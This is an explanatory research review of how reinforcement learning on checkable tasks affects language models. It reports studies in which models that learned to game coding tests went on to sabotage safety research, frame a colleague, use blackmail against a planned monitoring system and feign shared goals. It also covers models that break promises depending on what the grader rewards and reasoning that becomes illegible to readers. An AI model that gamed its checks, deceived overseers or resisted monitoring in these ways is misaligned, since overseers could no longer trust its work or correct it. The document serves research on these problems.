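Anthropic researchers reported in November 2025 that models that learned to game coding tasks from Anthropic's actual training also began to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious people, and pretend to share their developers' goals. None of that behavior had earned a reward (summarized in Jose and Stastny, *Shallow Beliefs*, 2026). *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor et al., 2025) also found misconduct after fine-tuning models on examples of gaming, mostly on harmless tasks. In one task, the model has to write a thank-you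 note, and the prompt reveals that the score depends on how many times phrases like "grateful" appear (described in Khursheed, Morris and Roger, *It's Just a Small Weapon*, 2026).

Jose and Stastny reproduced the spread with Llama-3.3-70B. They changed the tests for 103 programming problems so that correct programs would fail and the model could earn the reward only by gaming the tests. The prompt included hints that loopholes existed. After 24 training steps, the models that had learned to game the tests did so nearly every time.

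The researchers then measured misconduct in settings unrelated to coding tests. In one, the model works as a trading assistant and can frame a colleague to win approval for a larger role for itself. In another, it can use blackmail to block a planned system that would monitor it. An AI auditor also tested the models in 101 other scenarios. Misconduct rose as the models learned to game the tests, but not in runs where the model never learned to, so the cause was the gaming and not reinforcement learning on code in general.

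In other runs, the training prompt said that gaming the tests was acceptable in this case. The models gamed the tests just as much, but elsewhere they misbehaved only about as much as models that had never learned to game. The Anthropic study had found the same thing, and according to Jose and Stastny, this prompt change was the most reliable remedy tested in that study.

The checker gave the same rewards under both prompts, so the reward alone cannot explain the difference. One plausible explanation is that a model that games a test is following instructions if it was told that gaming is acceptable, but cheating if it wasn't. Pretraining has probably linked cheating with other bad behavior, so reinforcing cheating also strengthens that behavior.

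Jose and Stastny tested whether changing a model's opinion of gaming before training might also help. They first trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented gaming as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke well of gaming, even when challenged. But once it had learned to game, it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents. Its runs scored from 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misconduct, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. The model's stated opinion of gaming therefore poorly predicted how learning to game would affect its other behavior.

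### How far does gaming spread?

The wider misconduct does not always appear. In other experiments, some open models learned to game many kinds of coding tests but behaved almost exactly as before in other settings. Jose and Stastny also cite a replication in which reframing the prompt had no measurable benefit.

Gaming seems to carry over more reliably to similar tasks. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that learned to game number puzzles also gamed two other sets of programming problems, though less often on the harder set. Khursheed and colleagues trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on coding tasks with loopholes, and its rate of gaming on new coding problems rose from 3% to 38%. The rate rose only slightly on the written tasks from *School of Reward Hacks*, which the model already gamed often.

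Khursheed and colleagues also trained versions of the model to follow written rules, including one against gaming evaluations, before giving them the same coding tasks. These versions still learned to game the coding problems, where the checker rewarded it, but they gamed the written tasks less than the ordinary model did.

Standard tests can also miss misconduct that appears only in certain contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversations. The model gave harmful or hostile answers to general questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 25% when the prompt asked for the answer as code. Telling the model during training that the bad behavior was acceptable did not fully prevent such misconduct. It returned when a later prompt resembled the training prompt, even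 if the two had opposite meanings.

These experiments used imitation instead of RLVR, and the problem was smaller when models learned from their own outputs, as they do in RLVR. But Dubiński and colleagues note that the Anthropic study also found misconduct limited to certain contexts after RLHF on a model that had learned to game its training tasks, so RLHF had hidden the problem without removing it.

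### Pleasing the grader

A model that never games a test may still be honest only because it expects honesty to earn a reward. On most tasks, such a model behaves exactly like one that is trying to do what its developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart, using the experiment on OpenAI's o3 mentioned earlier.

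They began with matters of taste, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader prefers single quotes and users prefer double, and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If the first copy uses more single quotes than the second, the model is following the grader. They repeated this with other style choices, and with OpenAI's leadership or European law in place of the users.

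The four o3 checkpoints came from a reinforcement learning run meant to make the model more capable, with no safety training. The shift toward the grader held on average across 14 coding tests, but the balance changed much less when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and leadership. The later checkpoints had therefore become more responsive to the grader in particular, not just better at absorbing documents.

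The same method can test honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then finds that it can't finish the job without it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other had learned that the grader rewards honesty while the leadership wants the task finished.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
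|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents. The belief that graders reward finishing the task therefore barely changed its behavior, while the belief that they reward honesty made it keep the promise in most cases. The model could be honest, but its honesty depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar result.

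Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to game coding tests through RLVR. In short programming tasks, the grader's preference shifted the original gpt-oss-120b's choice of coding style by 33 percentage points on average, compared with 86 points for the version that had learned to game tests. For Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the shift grew less, from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so the training seems to have made them more responsive to graders in general. This fits the prediction that reinforcement learning favors strategies that work across many tasks.

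The results for o3 come from a single training run, and the attempt to find the same trend in Olmo 3 failed. The method also depends on the model recalling the invented documents at the right moment, which it does less reliably in complicated tasks. The checkpoints had no safety training, so they show the effects this kind of reinforcement learning can have on its own more clearly than a released model would, but they don't show how often the finished o3 breaks its promises.

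## Do models stop giving reasons that others can check?

If a model's honesty depends on what it predicts a grader will reward, people need a way to check its answers, and the obvious way is to read its reasons. But a checker that scores only the final answer does not directly reward those reasons.

Reasoning models usually write a chain of thought and then a final response. The chain of thought is for the model's own use, like a mathematician's scratch paper, so it can be messy or full of abandoned attempts without doing any harm. The final response is for a reader, who should be able to find a mistake in the argument. Many experiments on small models cannot separate the two, because the final response is a bare answer and the chain of thought is the only explanation.

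### Measuring what the reasoning is good for

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, defined two measures of a chain of thought. Causal importance measures how much the model's answer depends on the written reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off after its first $k$ tokens (words or parts of words), made the model answer at once, and recorded the probability $p_k$ of the answer it had given after all $T$ tokens. With $p_T$ as the probability after the full text, the measure is

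$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,\ p_T)$$

Here JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose a model ends up 99% likely to give its answer. If the probability of that answer was 10% for the first half of the reasoning and 99% for the rest, causal importance is about 0.36 (with base-2 logarithms). If it was already 90% at the first word and stayed there until the end, causal importance is about 0.03, because the model had nearly settled on its answer before it wrote anything.

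Sufficiency measures whether a reader could recover the answer from the reasoning alone. Yu and colleagues deleted the answer from the chain of thought and gave the remaining text $t'$ to GPT-4o-mini, with instructions to follow the reasoning and add nothing. GPT-4o-mini did this once with the question $q$ and once without it:

$$\text{SR} = \mathbf{1}\left[\,a(t') = a(q, t')\,\right]$$

Here $a$ is the answer GPT-4o-mini reached, and the score is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they differ. If the reasoning contains only a plan to rotate a grid and delete a row, a reader who cannot see the grid cannot work out the answer, so the score is 0. The measure is lenient because a chain of thought can score 1 without containing every step.

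### Accuracy without informative reasoning

Yu and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 40 separate tasks, mostly puzzles and short exercises such as rotating a grid of numbers or solving a small sudoku. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Reasoning that was uninformative at the start rarely improved. In an extreme case, a Llama model trained on a number puzzle ended up copying the placeholder "reasoning process here" from the prompt as its entire chain of thought.

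Causal importance and sufficiency both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks with smaller gains, sufficiency fell in 63% of cases. But both measures also rose in a separate run on hard competition mathematics, where accuracy rose by 45 points, from 11% to 56%. Causal importance went from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42.

Yu and colleagues suspected that the model could learn many of the puzzles without written reasoning, so they trained more copies to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, these copies were about 5 points more accurate on average than those that reasoned first. On tasks where at least one measure had ended higher, the copies that reasoned first were 18 points more accurate. The reward therefore seems to preserve the reasoning only when the model needs it to get the answer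 right.

Larger models may keep more of their reasoning. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on stories in which characters move objects while others are out of the room. The questions ask where one character thinks another believes an object is. During reinforcement learning, a model with 1.5 billion parameters shortened its responses by 88% while its accuracy on one test rose from 41% to 79%. Models with 7 billion parameters gave responses about as long as before.

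Lu and colleagues also removed the concluding sentence from the trained models' reasoning and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini. On the hardest questions, reasoning from one of the 7-billion-parameter models raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 31% to 77%, while reasoning from a 3-billion-parameter model raised it to 56%. So the larger model still gave reasons that a reader could use. Fine-tuning on answers alone worked about as well as reinforcement learning, which supports the explanation that models can learn such tasks without reasoning in words.

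### Two repairs

Yu and colleagues found two ways to make the reasoning more informative. One was to fine-tune the model on a few worked solutions before RLVR. They chose eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero, then asked OpenAI's o3-mini to write solutions as if teaching a student. The table shows approximate values after the RLVR that followed.

| Worked solutions | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
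|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without worked solutions to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. This complicates the idea that the tasks didn't need reasoning. The model could reach 30% without it but would have done better with good reasoning, which RLVR alone did not produce. RLVR can reinforce only what the model already writes sometimes, and two examples were enough to change what it wrote.

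The other repair needs no worked solutions. Yu and colleagues added a response's causal importance or sufficiency score to its reward for a correct answer. Raising one measure generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise its sufficiency score just by copying the question into its reasoning, so they also tested a stricter version that removes any paraphrase of the question, and the gains remained.

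However, neither measure tests whether one step follows from another, so a chain of thought can score well on both and still be nonsense. One model trained with the sufficiency reward had to find the fewest swaps needed to make a string of ones and zeros alternate. It counted ten swaps for each of the two possible patterns, then concluded that the minimum was −1 "because both scenarios require the same number of swaps". A reader can easily recover −1 from this text.

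### Right answers from wrong reasoning

In the competition mathematics run, a solution with the same gap earned full reward. The problem was to find the area between the lines $y = |x|$ and $y = -|x| + 3$. That region is a square standing on one corner, with an area of 4.5. After training, the model described a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), which is the wrong region but also has an area of 4.5. Yu and colleagues present this solution as an example of longer, clearer reasoning, and it is more detailed than the one the model wrote before training.

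Chen, He and Zhao (2026) found in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* that such luck is common on problems a model can barely solve. They trained three models of at most 3 billion parameters and looked at problems each had initially solved less than 10% of the time. On 17% to 30% of these problems, depending on the model, correct attempts appeared during training, but the success rate was still below 10% at the end.

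The researchers then had GPT-5 mini rate the reasoning in correct attempts from 0 to 5. The ratings were much lower on the problems the model never learned. In one attempt, the model had to find the volume of a region in which all coordinates are positive or zero. It drew a square with corners at negative coordinates, calculated an area of 256, multiplied it by one-eighth without explaining why, and got the correct answer, 32.

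GRPO gives an attempt that reaches the correct answer by luck as much credit as a flawless solution, but Chen and colleagues found that the model learned little from this reward. Replaying correct attempts more often did not help, and adding similar problems or easier subproblems helped only slightly. The gradients from the lucky attempts overlapped little with those from other problems, so updates that reinforced lucky solutions had little in common with updates that improved the model elsewhere.

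This limits the harm, because a fluke that works on one problem is unlikely to become a general habit. On the problems the models did learn, the reasoning behind correct answers improved substantially during training, even though the checker scored only the answers. Rewarding answers can improve reasoning when sound reasoning is the most dependable way to get them right. However, an AI judge rated the reasoning, and the study covers only small models and mathematics.

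### Training a model to write for a reader

Before the term RLVR existed, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school arithmetic, with correct answers as the only goal. Its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as training went on, especially on problems the model could not solve reliably, where readers most need to catch mistakes.

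Kirchner and colleagues proposed to train for legibility, meaning that a reader can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Their method is a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. It repeats the following steps:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover receives an instruction to be either helpful or sneaky. In the helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that convince it.
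3. The new solutions, including the deceptive ones, go into the verifier's next round of training.

A vague solution is hard to tell from a sneaky one, so the helpful prover earns more reward by making each step easy to check. Over several rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging its solutions, even though the reward didn't use any human judgments. By the end of training, its solutions were as legible as those the model wrote before training, and far more of them were correct.

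*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the legible prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the model trained only on correctness. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax" and thought that their design might exaggerate it, since the model had to use the same text as both its scratch paper and its explanation.

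Kim and Lee trained one model, the solver, only to find answers and a second, the translator, to turn each solution into a version that a small verifier could check. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and the translator's versions got 56.9% right. A model they trained with a method like Kirchner's got 22.3%. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, and their models were small and weak by current standards.

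A translator's explanation may be a sound argument for the solver's answer without describing how the solver found it. This hardly matters for a mathematical result, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was found, but it matters a great deal to a reader who wants to know why a model recommended one job applicant over another. Kirchner and colleagues still preferred translation to training the chain of thought itself, because that training might teach a model to hide its intentions.

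### From final answers to proofs

By early 2025, reasoning models did about as well as strong human competitors in math contests that ask for a number. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven of them on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which require written proofs. Human experts graded the final solutions without seeing the chains of thought, so the test measured the reasons the models gave to a reader.

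Seven of the eleven models scored below 5%. DeepSeek's original R1, which had scored 79.8% on the AIME competition, earned 2.0 of 42 points. The best model available before the contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about 25%, and a version of R1 released that May scored 30%. These results show that the models' proof writing had not kept up with their ability to find answers, though the contrast with AIME overstates the gap because Olympiad problems are harder. They don't show that RLVR had made the models worse at proofs, since nobody tested them before that stage.

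Some of the mistakes look like habits from training on final answers. Models checked a few small cases and asserted that the pattern always held, which is often good enough when only the final number is graded. Many put a final answer in a box when the problem called for a proof. One model, QwQ, correctly found that the solution was every even number, but then concluded that the answer had to be a single integer and boxed the number 2. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem. Petrov and colleagues mention only two of the 264 attempts, both by o3, that admitted failure.

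Later that year, DeepSeek trained a model on the proofs themselves (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeekMath-V2*). Mathematicians first graded AI-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound but with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). A verifier model then learned to list a proof's faults and predict its grade. At first its reward depended on the grade alone. This repeated the original problem, because the verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right grade for invented reasons. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model to score whether the listed faults were real, and multiplied the verifier's reward by that score.

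The verifier then supplied the reward for a model that wrote proofs. The model also had to criticize and grade its own work, because it had tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The proof's grade made up 76% of the reward, and the quality of the self-criticism made up the other 24%. If the criticism is otherwise accurate, the rewards are as follows.

| True grade of the proof | Grade the model gives itself | Reward |
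|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The reward is higher for admitting a flaw than for hiding it, and highest for fixing it, much as the Brier reward favors honest confidence. The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, while the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs. When the model did not fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its attempt. However, it had far more computing power per problem than the models in *Proof or Bluff?*, since it could generate and refine hundreds of proofs and check each one 64 times.

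A formal proof goes further, because a program can check every step. A timeline from the organization behind Lean, a widely used proof checker, lists several such proofs from spring 2026, including Google DeepMind's autonomous proofs of nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model, and about 45% came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the results cover 372 open problems, 90 of them on an AI-compiled list of the 500 most important in mathematics. OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

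In about 18 months, AI systems went from failing at olympiad proofs to settling major open problems. DeepSeek's account suggests that scoring the argument itself was important to this progress, but models also grew and used more computing power, and OpenAI has not explained how it trained its model.

Even a perfect formal proof leaves out some of what readers want. Lean verifies that the steps establish a formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the statement matches the original problem, as Leech and colleagues point out. The code may also explain little about why the theorem is true. At the startup Axiom, human mathematicians add a written explanation after the company's system produces a Lean proof, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised better citations and exposition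 in future releases. Programs can score a proof's validity but not how well it is explained, and validity has improved faster.

### Arguments that nobody can reliably score

The recovery in mathematics depended on agreement about what makes a good argument. Mathematicians could grade proofs on a common scale, and a model could learn from their grades, because readers usually agree on what counts as a fault in a proof. Other fields have this agreement to varying degrees. Engineers can often agree that a safety calculation skips a step, but two thoughtful people advising a woman about caring for her father may disagree about which considerations are relevant. A grader would then have to take a side before calling a step unjustified.

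The prover-verifier game has this difficulty too, because the verifier learns from problems with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover for convincing the verifier, whether or not the solution was correct. The prover eventually found solutions that convinced the verifier but were wrong more than 80% of the time. Developers who use AI judges and written rubrics to score open-ended arguments face a similar risk.

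Legibility learned in mathematics might instead carry over to other subjects. Kirchner and colleagues hoped it would, but they trained on only one dataset. The idea is plausible because refusal spread from mathematics to factual questions in the experiment by Song and colleagues. To test the idea, researchers could train one copy of a model on final answers and another on proofs that readers can check, have both write arguments about law or business, and ask experts to find the mistakes. If the experts found the second copy's mistakes more easily, training on checkable proofs would have made the model easier to check in subjects where nobody can score its arguments directly.

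## Does open-ended work such as writing and advice get worse or less varied?

Someone who asks for a wedding speech or advice about a job offer wants a good response, and sometimes several different ones to choose from. Training on checkable tasks could affect both quality and variety.

Researchers often use "failure to generalize" both when training improves writing less than mathematics and when it makes writing worse, which makes the two easy to confuse. Suppose training raises a model's mathematics score from 50 to 80. If its writing score rises from 50 to 55, someone who needs an essay should still prefer the trained model. If the writing score falls to 45, the training has made the writing worse.

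### Passing reasoning from one model to another

Li, Pang and Yu (2026), in *RLVR Training of LLMs Does Not Improve Thinking Ability for General QA*, measured how much good reasoning helps. They had one model write a chain of thought, put that text at the start of a different model's response, and had the second model write only the final answer.

The experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The mathematics test had 200 hard competition problems. The general test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which an AI judge compares a model's responses to 805 varied requests with an older GPT-4 model's responses to the same requests. The table shows results for the smallest and largest models.

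| Model that reasons | Model that answers | Mathematics accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 1.7B | 67.0% | 46.0% |
| 8B | 1.7B | 82.5% | 56.6% |
| 1.7B | 8B | 66.0% | 61.2% |
| 8B | 8B | 83.5% | 67.7% |

In mathematics, the larger model's reasoning raised the small model's accuracy by 15.5 points, and the size of the answering model hardly mattered. On general requests, better reasoning added 10.6 points, while a larger answering model added 15.2.

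So good reasoning helped less on general requests, but it still helped a good deal. Part of the difference comes from the tasks themselves. The answering model can simply copy a correct number from the reasoning, but it still has to write an essay itself, however good the plan is.

The paper's title makes a stronger claim than this experiment supports. The three models differ in size, and the comparison includes no model from before RLVR. Oh and colleagues point out that the smaller Qwen3 models are distilled from larger ones and had no RLVR of their own.

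In a separate mathematics experiment, Li and colleagues applied RLVR to the smallest model, which raised its accuracy from 55.0% to 64.2%. They then combined parts of the original and trained models. The trained model's reasoning with the original model's answering scored 62.6%, and the reverse combination scored 62.5%. Even in mathematics, training improved the answering about as much as the reasoning. A direct test of the title's claim would give the original model the trained model's reasoning on general requests and check whether its responses improved.

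### Questions from law, medicine and finance

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 released models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. The 16 benchmarks covered mathematics, programming, law, finance, medicine and fact-checking. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the domains a model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points in the others.

These averages combine very different results. Outside their training domains, 12 of the 18 models got worse, and the changes ranged from −28 to +24 points. The developers used different data, algorithms and starting models, so RLVR may not explain the differences.

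In a controlled experiment, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of a small distilled model, each on 40,000 problems from a different area. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 points on the other tests. When they repeated the mathematics training with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points elsewhere. In both models, the gain in mathematics exceeded the change elsewhere by about 5 points, but only one model got worse elsewhere. These runs therefore give stronger evidence that mathematics training helps other subjects less than it helps mathematics, and weaker evidence that it harms them.

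Training on mathematics also improved programming, but it made performance worse on questions about law, medicine, finance and facts, which involve less formal reasoning. The copy trained on a mixture of such subjects also got worse on these questions, although it improved in mathematics.

The study shows how RLVR carries over to unfamiliar subjects, but all its benchmarks have answers that a program can check, as medical exam questions do. It doesn't test open-ended advice, such as weighing and explaining the risks for a frightened patient who asks what to do next.

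### Imitation causes the larger losses

Much of the evidence that reasoning models do badly outside mathematics comes from models that learned by imitation. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared imitation with RLVR by training copies of one pretrained model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems. One copy was trained with RLVR. Two others imitated a larger model's correct solutions, one with long reasoning and one without.

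| Version | Average on four mathematics tests | Average on four other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 45.7 |
| Imitation, with long reasoning | 49.8 | 21.1 |
| Imitation, without long reasoning | 32.3 | 29.0 |
| RLVR | 53.8 | 53.2 |

The four other tests covered questions about a conversation, common sense about time, instruction following and the detection of false statements. RLVR raised the average score by 7.5 points, while imitation lowered it by 17 to 25 points. Researchers who grouped all three trained models together as "reasoning models" could easily blame RLVR for the drop that imitation caused.

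The improvement after RLVR is less impressive than it looks, because more than half of it came from the conversation test, on which the pretrained model had scored only 10%. Pretrained models often do badly on such tests because they don't respond in the expected form, so RLVR may mainly have taught this model to answer the question. The model's instruction-following score rose only from 69.2 to 70.0, whereas R1-Zero's fell during a long RLVR run.

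The 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* gives a more precise explanation. How well training carried over to other tasks depended on whether the model learned from text it had written itself. Training on the model's own outputs carried over well even when the training was supervised. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that a model forgets less when training keeps it close to its original behavior.

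### Chat and creative writing

In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) tested models on open-ended requests and concluded that the long reasoning learned through RLVR doesn't carry over well to tasks such as outlining an essay or planning meals. Their scores for three versions of Qwen2.5-7B are more mixed than this conclusion suggests. WildBench, which uses requests from real users, is scored from −100 to 100, and the other two tests are scored from 0 to 100.

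| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | −65.8 | 4.5 | 39.1 |
| RLVR on mathematics (SimpleRL-Zoo) | 4.9 | 35.4 | 53.2 |
| Qwen's own chat version | 22.2 | 37.1 | 49.8 |

The model trained on mathematics did far better on all three tests than the pretrained model it started from. It was well behind the version given ordinary chat training on WildBench (requests from real users), slightly behind it on AlpacaEval and slightly ahead of it in creative writing.

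A pretrained model is a low baseline for open-ended work because it has not learned to behave like an assistant. Developers usually apply RLVR to a model that can already hold a conversation, and that model's open-ended work has more room to get worse.

Models that learned mathematical reasoning by imitation had very uneven results. DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored −29.8 on WildBench and 40.1 in creative writing, below Qwen's chat version on both. OpenThinker2, a distilled model of the same size, scored 15.8 and 68.4, and was much better than the chat version at creative writing. The results evidently depend heavily on the choice of examples and starting model.

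The best-known evidence on the other side is R1. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a win rate of 87.6% for R1 on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 70.0% for DeepSeek's conventional V3. But just before the last stage of training, which introduced preference-based rewards, R1 scored 62.1%, still below V3. Its final score therefore doesn't prove that learning to reason about mathematics makes a model better at everything.

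The 5.7-point gain during the earlier RLVR stage came in a model that had already had some fine-tuning on conversations. Its open-ended responses improved, though less than its mathematics did.

Reasoning can improve a model's chat responses if the reward covers chat. When Bhaskar and colleagues used a model of human preferences as the reward, models that reasoned before answering did better on chat tests than models that answered immediately.

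### Does RLVR narrow what a model can reach?

A model can become more accurate on its first attempt while losing the ability to solve some problems at all. To detect this, researchers use pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

The score on a test is the average over its problems. Take an invented test with two problems.

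| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 5% | 18% | 69% | Almost 100% |
| After training | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 50% | 55% |

The trained model does much better with one attempt because training has made it more reliable on problem A. With ten attempts, the original model does better, because it still solves problem B occasionally and training has almost eliminated those successes.

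In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue and colleagues found this reversal in real models from several families. The RLVR-trained models did better with few attempts, and their original versions did better with many. They concluded that RLVR had not created fundamentally new ways of reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) confirms the main result for two smaller models. After training on 7,500 competition problems, these models were more accurate but did not solve more problems when given many attempts.

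Other results, however, suggest that reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model can solve. Bangera and Gupta gave their one-billion-parameter model 256 attempts at each arithmetic problem, and the share it solved at least once rose from 94.5% to 96.9% during RLVR. This is weak evidence because the test had only 128 problems, so the increase amounts to three problems. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) cites several studies in which carefully structured reinforcement learning expanded what models could solve, but in its own experiments with artificial tasks, RLVR-trained models failed on harder tasks unlike those in training.

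Lucky guesses also raise scores more when $k$ is large. If a blind guess at a whole-number answer has a 1% chance of being right, 256 guesses have a 92% chance of including the right answer. An original model that guesses more widely could therefore outscore a trained one without reasoning better on any problem.

When a program can check the answers to a math problem, a rare success can be very valuable because the program can pick it out from hundreds of failures. But a person who wants a wedding speech won't read 256 drafts to find the best one. For most open-ended work, a model that reliably writes a good draft is more useful than one that occasionally writes a brilliant one, so losing some variety may be acceptable if typical responses improve. Lost variety matters more in research or fiction, where one unusual idea can be worth many ordinary ones.

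### Different words and different ideas

Pass@k doesn't measure how varied the responses are. A model that solves every problem by the same method gets a perfect score.

Another weakness of most simple measures of variety is that they compare words, not ideas. Suppose a woman asks how to keep her job while looking after her father. "Share the care with your brother" and "Get your sibling to take turns" have almost no words in common but make the same suggestion. "Ask your employer for shorter days" and "Ask your employer for a transfer" share most of their words but would change her life in different ways. A model could therefore score as less varied when it has lost only phrasings, or score as varied when it is rewording one idea.

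The fall in entropy during RLVR therefore doesn't show whether the responses that became rare contained different ideas. To find out, researchers have to group responses by meaning and count the groups, preferably with human readers checking that the groups make sense.

Preference training also reduces variety, and in theory it can do so more strongly than RLVR. At the optimum for a single prompt, RLVR leaves the proportions among correct responses unchanged. A reward model, however, gives almost every response a different number. With the same kind of KL penalty, the probability of response $a$ relative to response $b$ changes by a factor of

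$$e^{(r_a - r_b)/\beta}$$

Suppose two openings for a speech are equally likely before training, the reward model scores them 2.0 and 1.5, and $\beta$ is 0.1. At the optimum, the first opening is about 148 times as likely as the second, even though many readers would be happy with either.

Real RLVR runs can reduce variety too, because they use small samples and weak penalties. But if a commercial model keeps giving its fictional characters the same names, preference training is at least as plausible a cause as RLVR.

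### Staying in character

Role-play tests whether a model can change its manner on request. Oh and colleagues trained several versions of one model on mathematics with matched training budgets, then measured how consistently each stayed in character on the PersonaGym benchmark.

| Training | Consistency in character |
|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 3.19 |
| RLVR | 3.06 |
| Imitation of ordinary solutions | 2.53 |
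| Imitation of solutions rewritten in character | 3.31 |
| RLVR with personas mixed in | 3.41 |

RLVR lowered consistency by 0.13, a drop small enough that it might not reappear in another run. Training the model to imitate ordinary solutions lowered it five times as much. Imitating solutions written in character did not lower it, so the loss depended on both the method and the examples.

The highest-scoring version was trained like the ordinary RLVR version, except that each mathematics problem came with a randomly chosen persona, such as a job or a character trait. The checker still scored only the answer. If RLVR filters styles by how often they lead to correct answers, the personas give the model practice at being correct in many styles, which should make it less likely to settle on one.

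The change did little harm to accuracy in mathematics. On a harder test than the training problems, accuracy was 48.6% with the most helpful persona, compared with 49.6% after ordinary RLVR, and 41.0% with the least helpful persona, compared with 34.0%. A developer can apparently protect at least one behavior by varying the prompts, without scoring the behavior itself.

Oh and colleagues also had an AI judge compare two released models that were told to answer math problems as a kindergartener. The judge rated Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct more childlike in 50% of comparisons and the larger, RLVR-trained Qwen3-32B more childlike in 33%, with the rest tied. The models come from different companies and differ in many ways besides RLVR, so the controlled runs are much better evidence.

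### Training on a word game

Some checkable tasks do not favor one fixed method. In *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) used RLVR to train models on a version of Codenames, a word-association game. One player sees which words on a board are targets and gives a one-word clue that connects several of them. Another player uses the clue to guess the targets. For "chair", "altar" and "stage", a good clue might be "platform".

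The game requires a player to think of many possible connections and then choose one that excludes the other words. A program can score the result even though nobody has defined what makes a clue creative. The reward is the share of targets guessed, minus the share of non-targets guessed, minus the share of guesses that aren't on the board. If there are four targets and four non-targets, and the guesser picks three targets and one non-target, the reward is $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$. When the model gave the clue, a separate Gemini model made the guesses.

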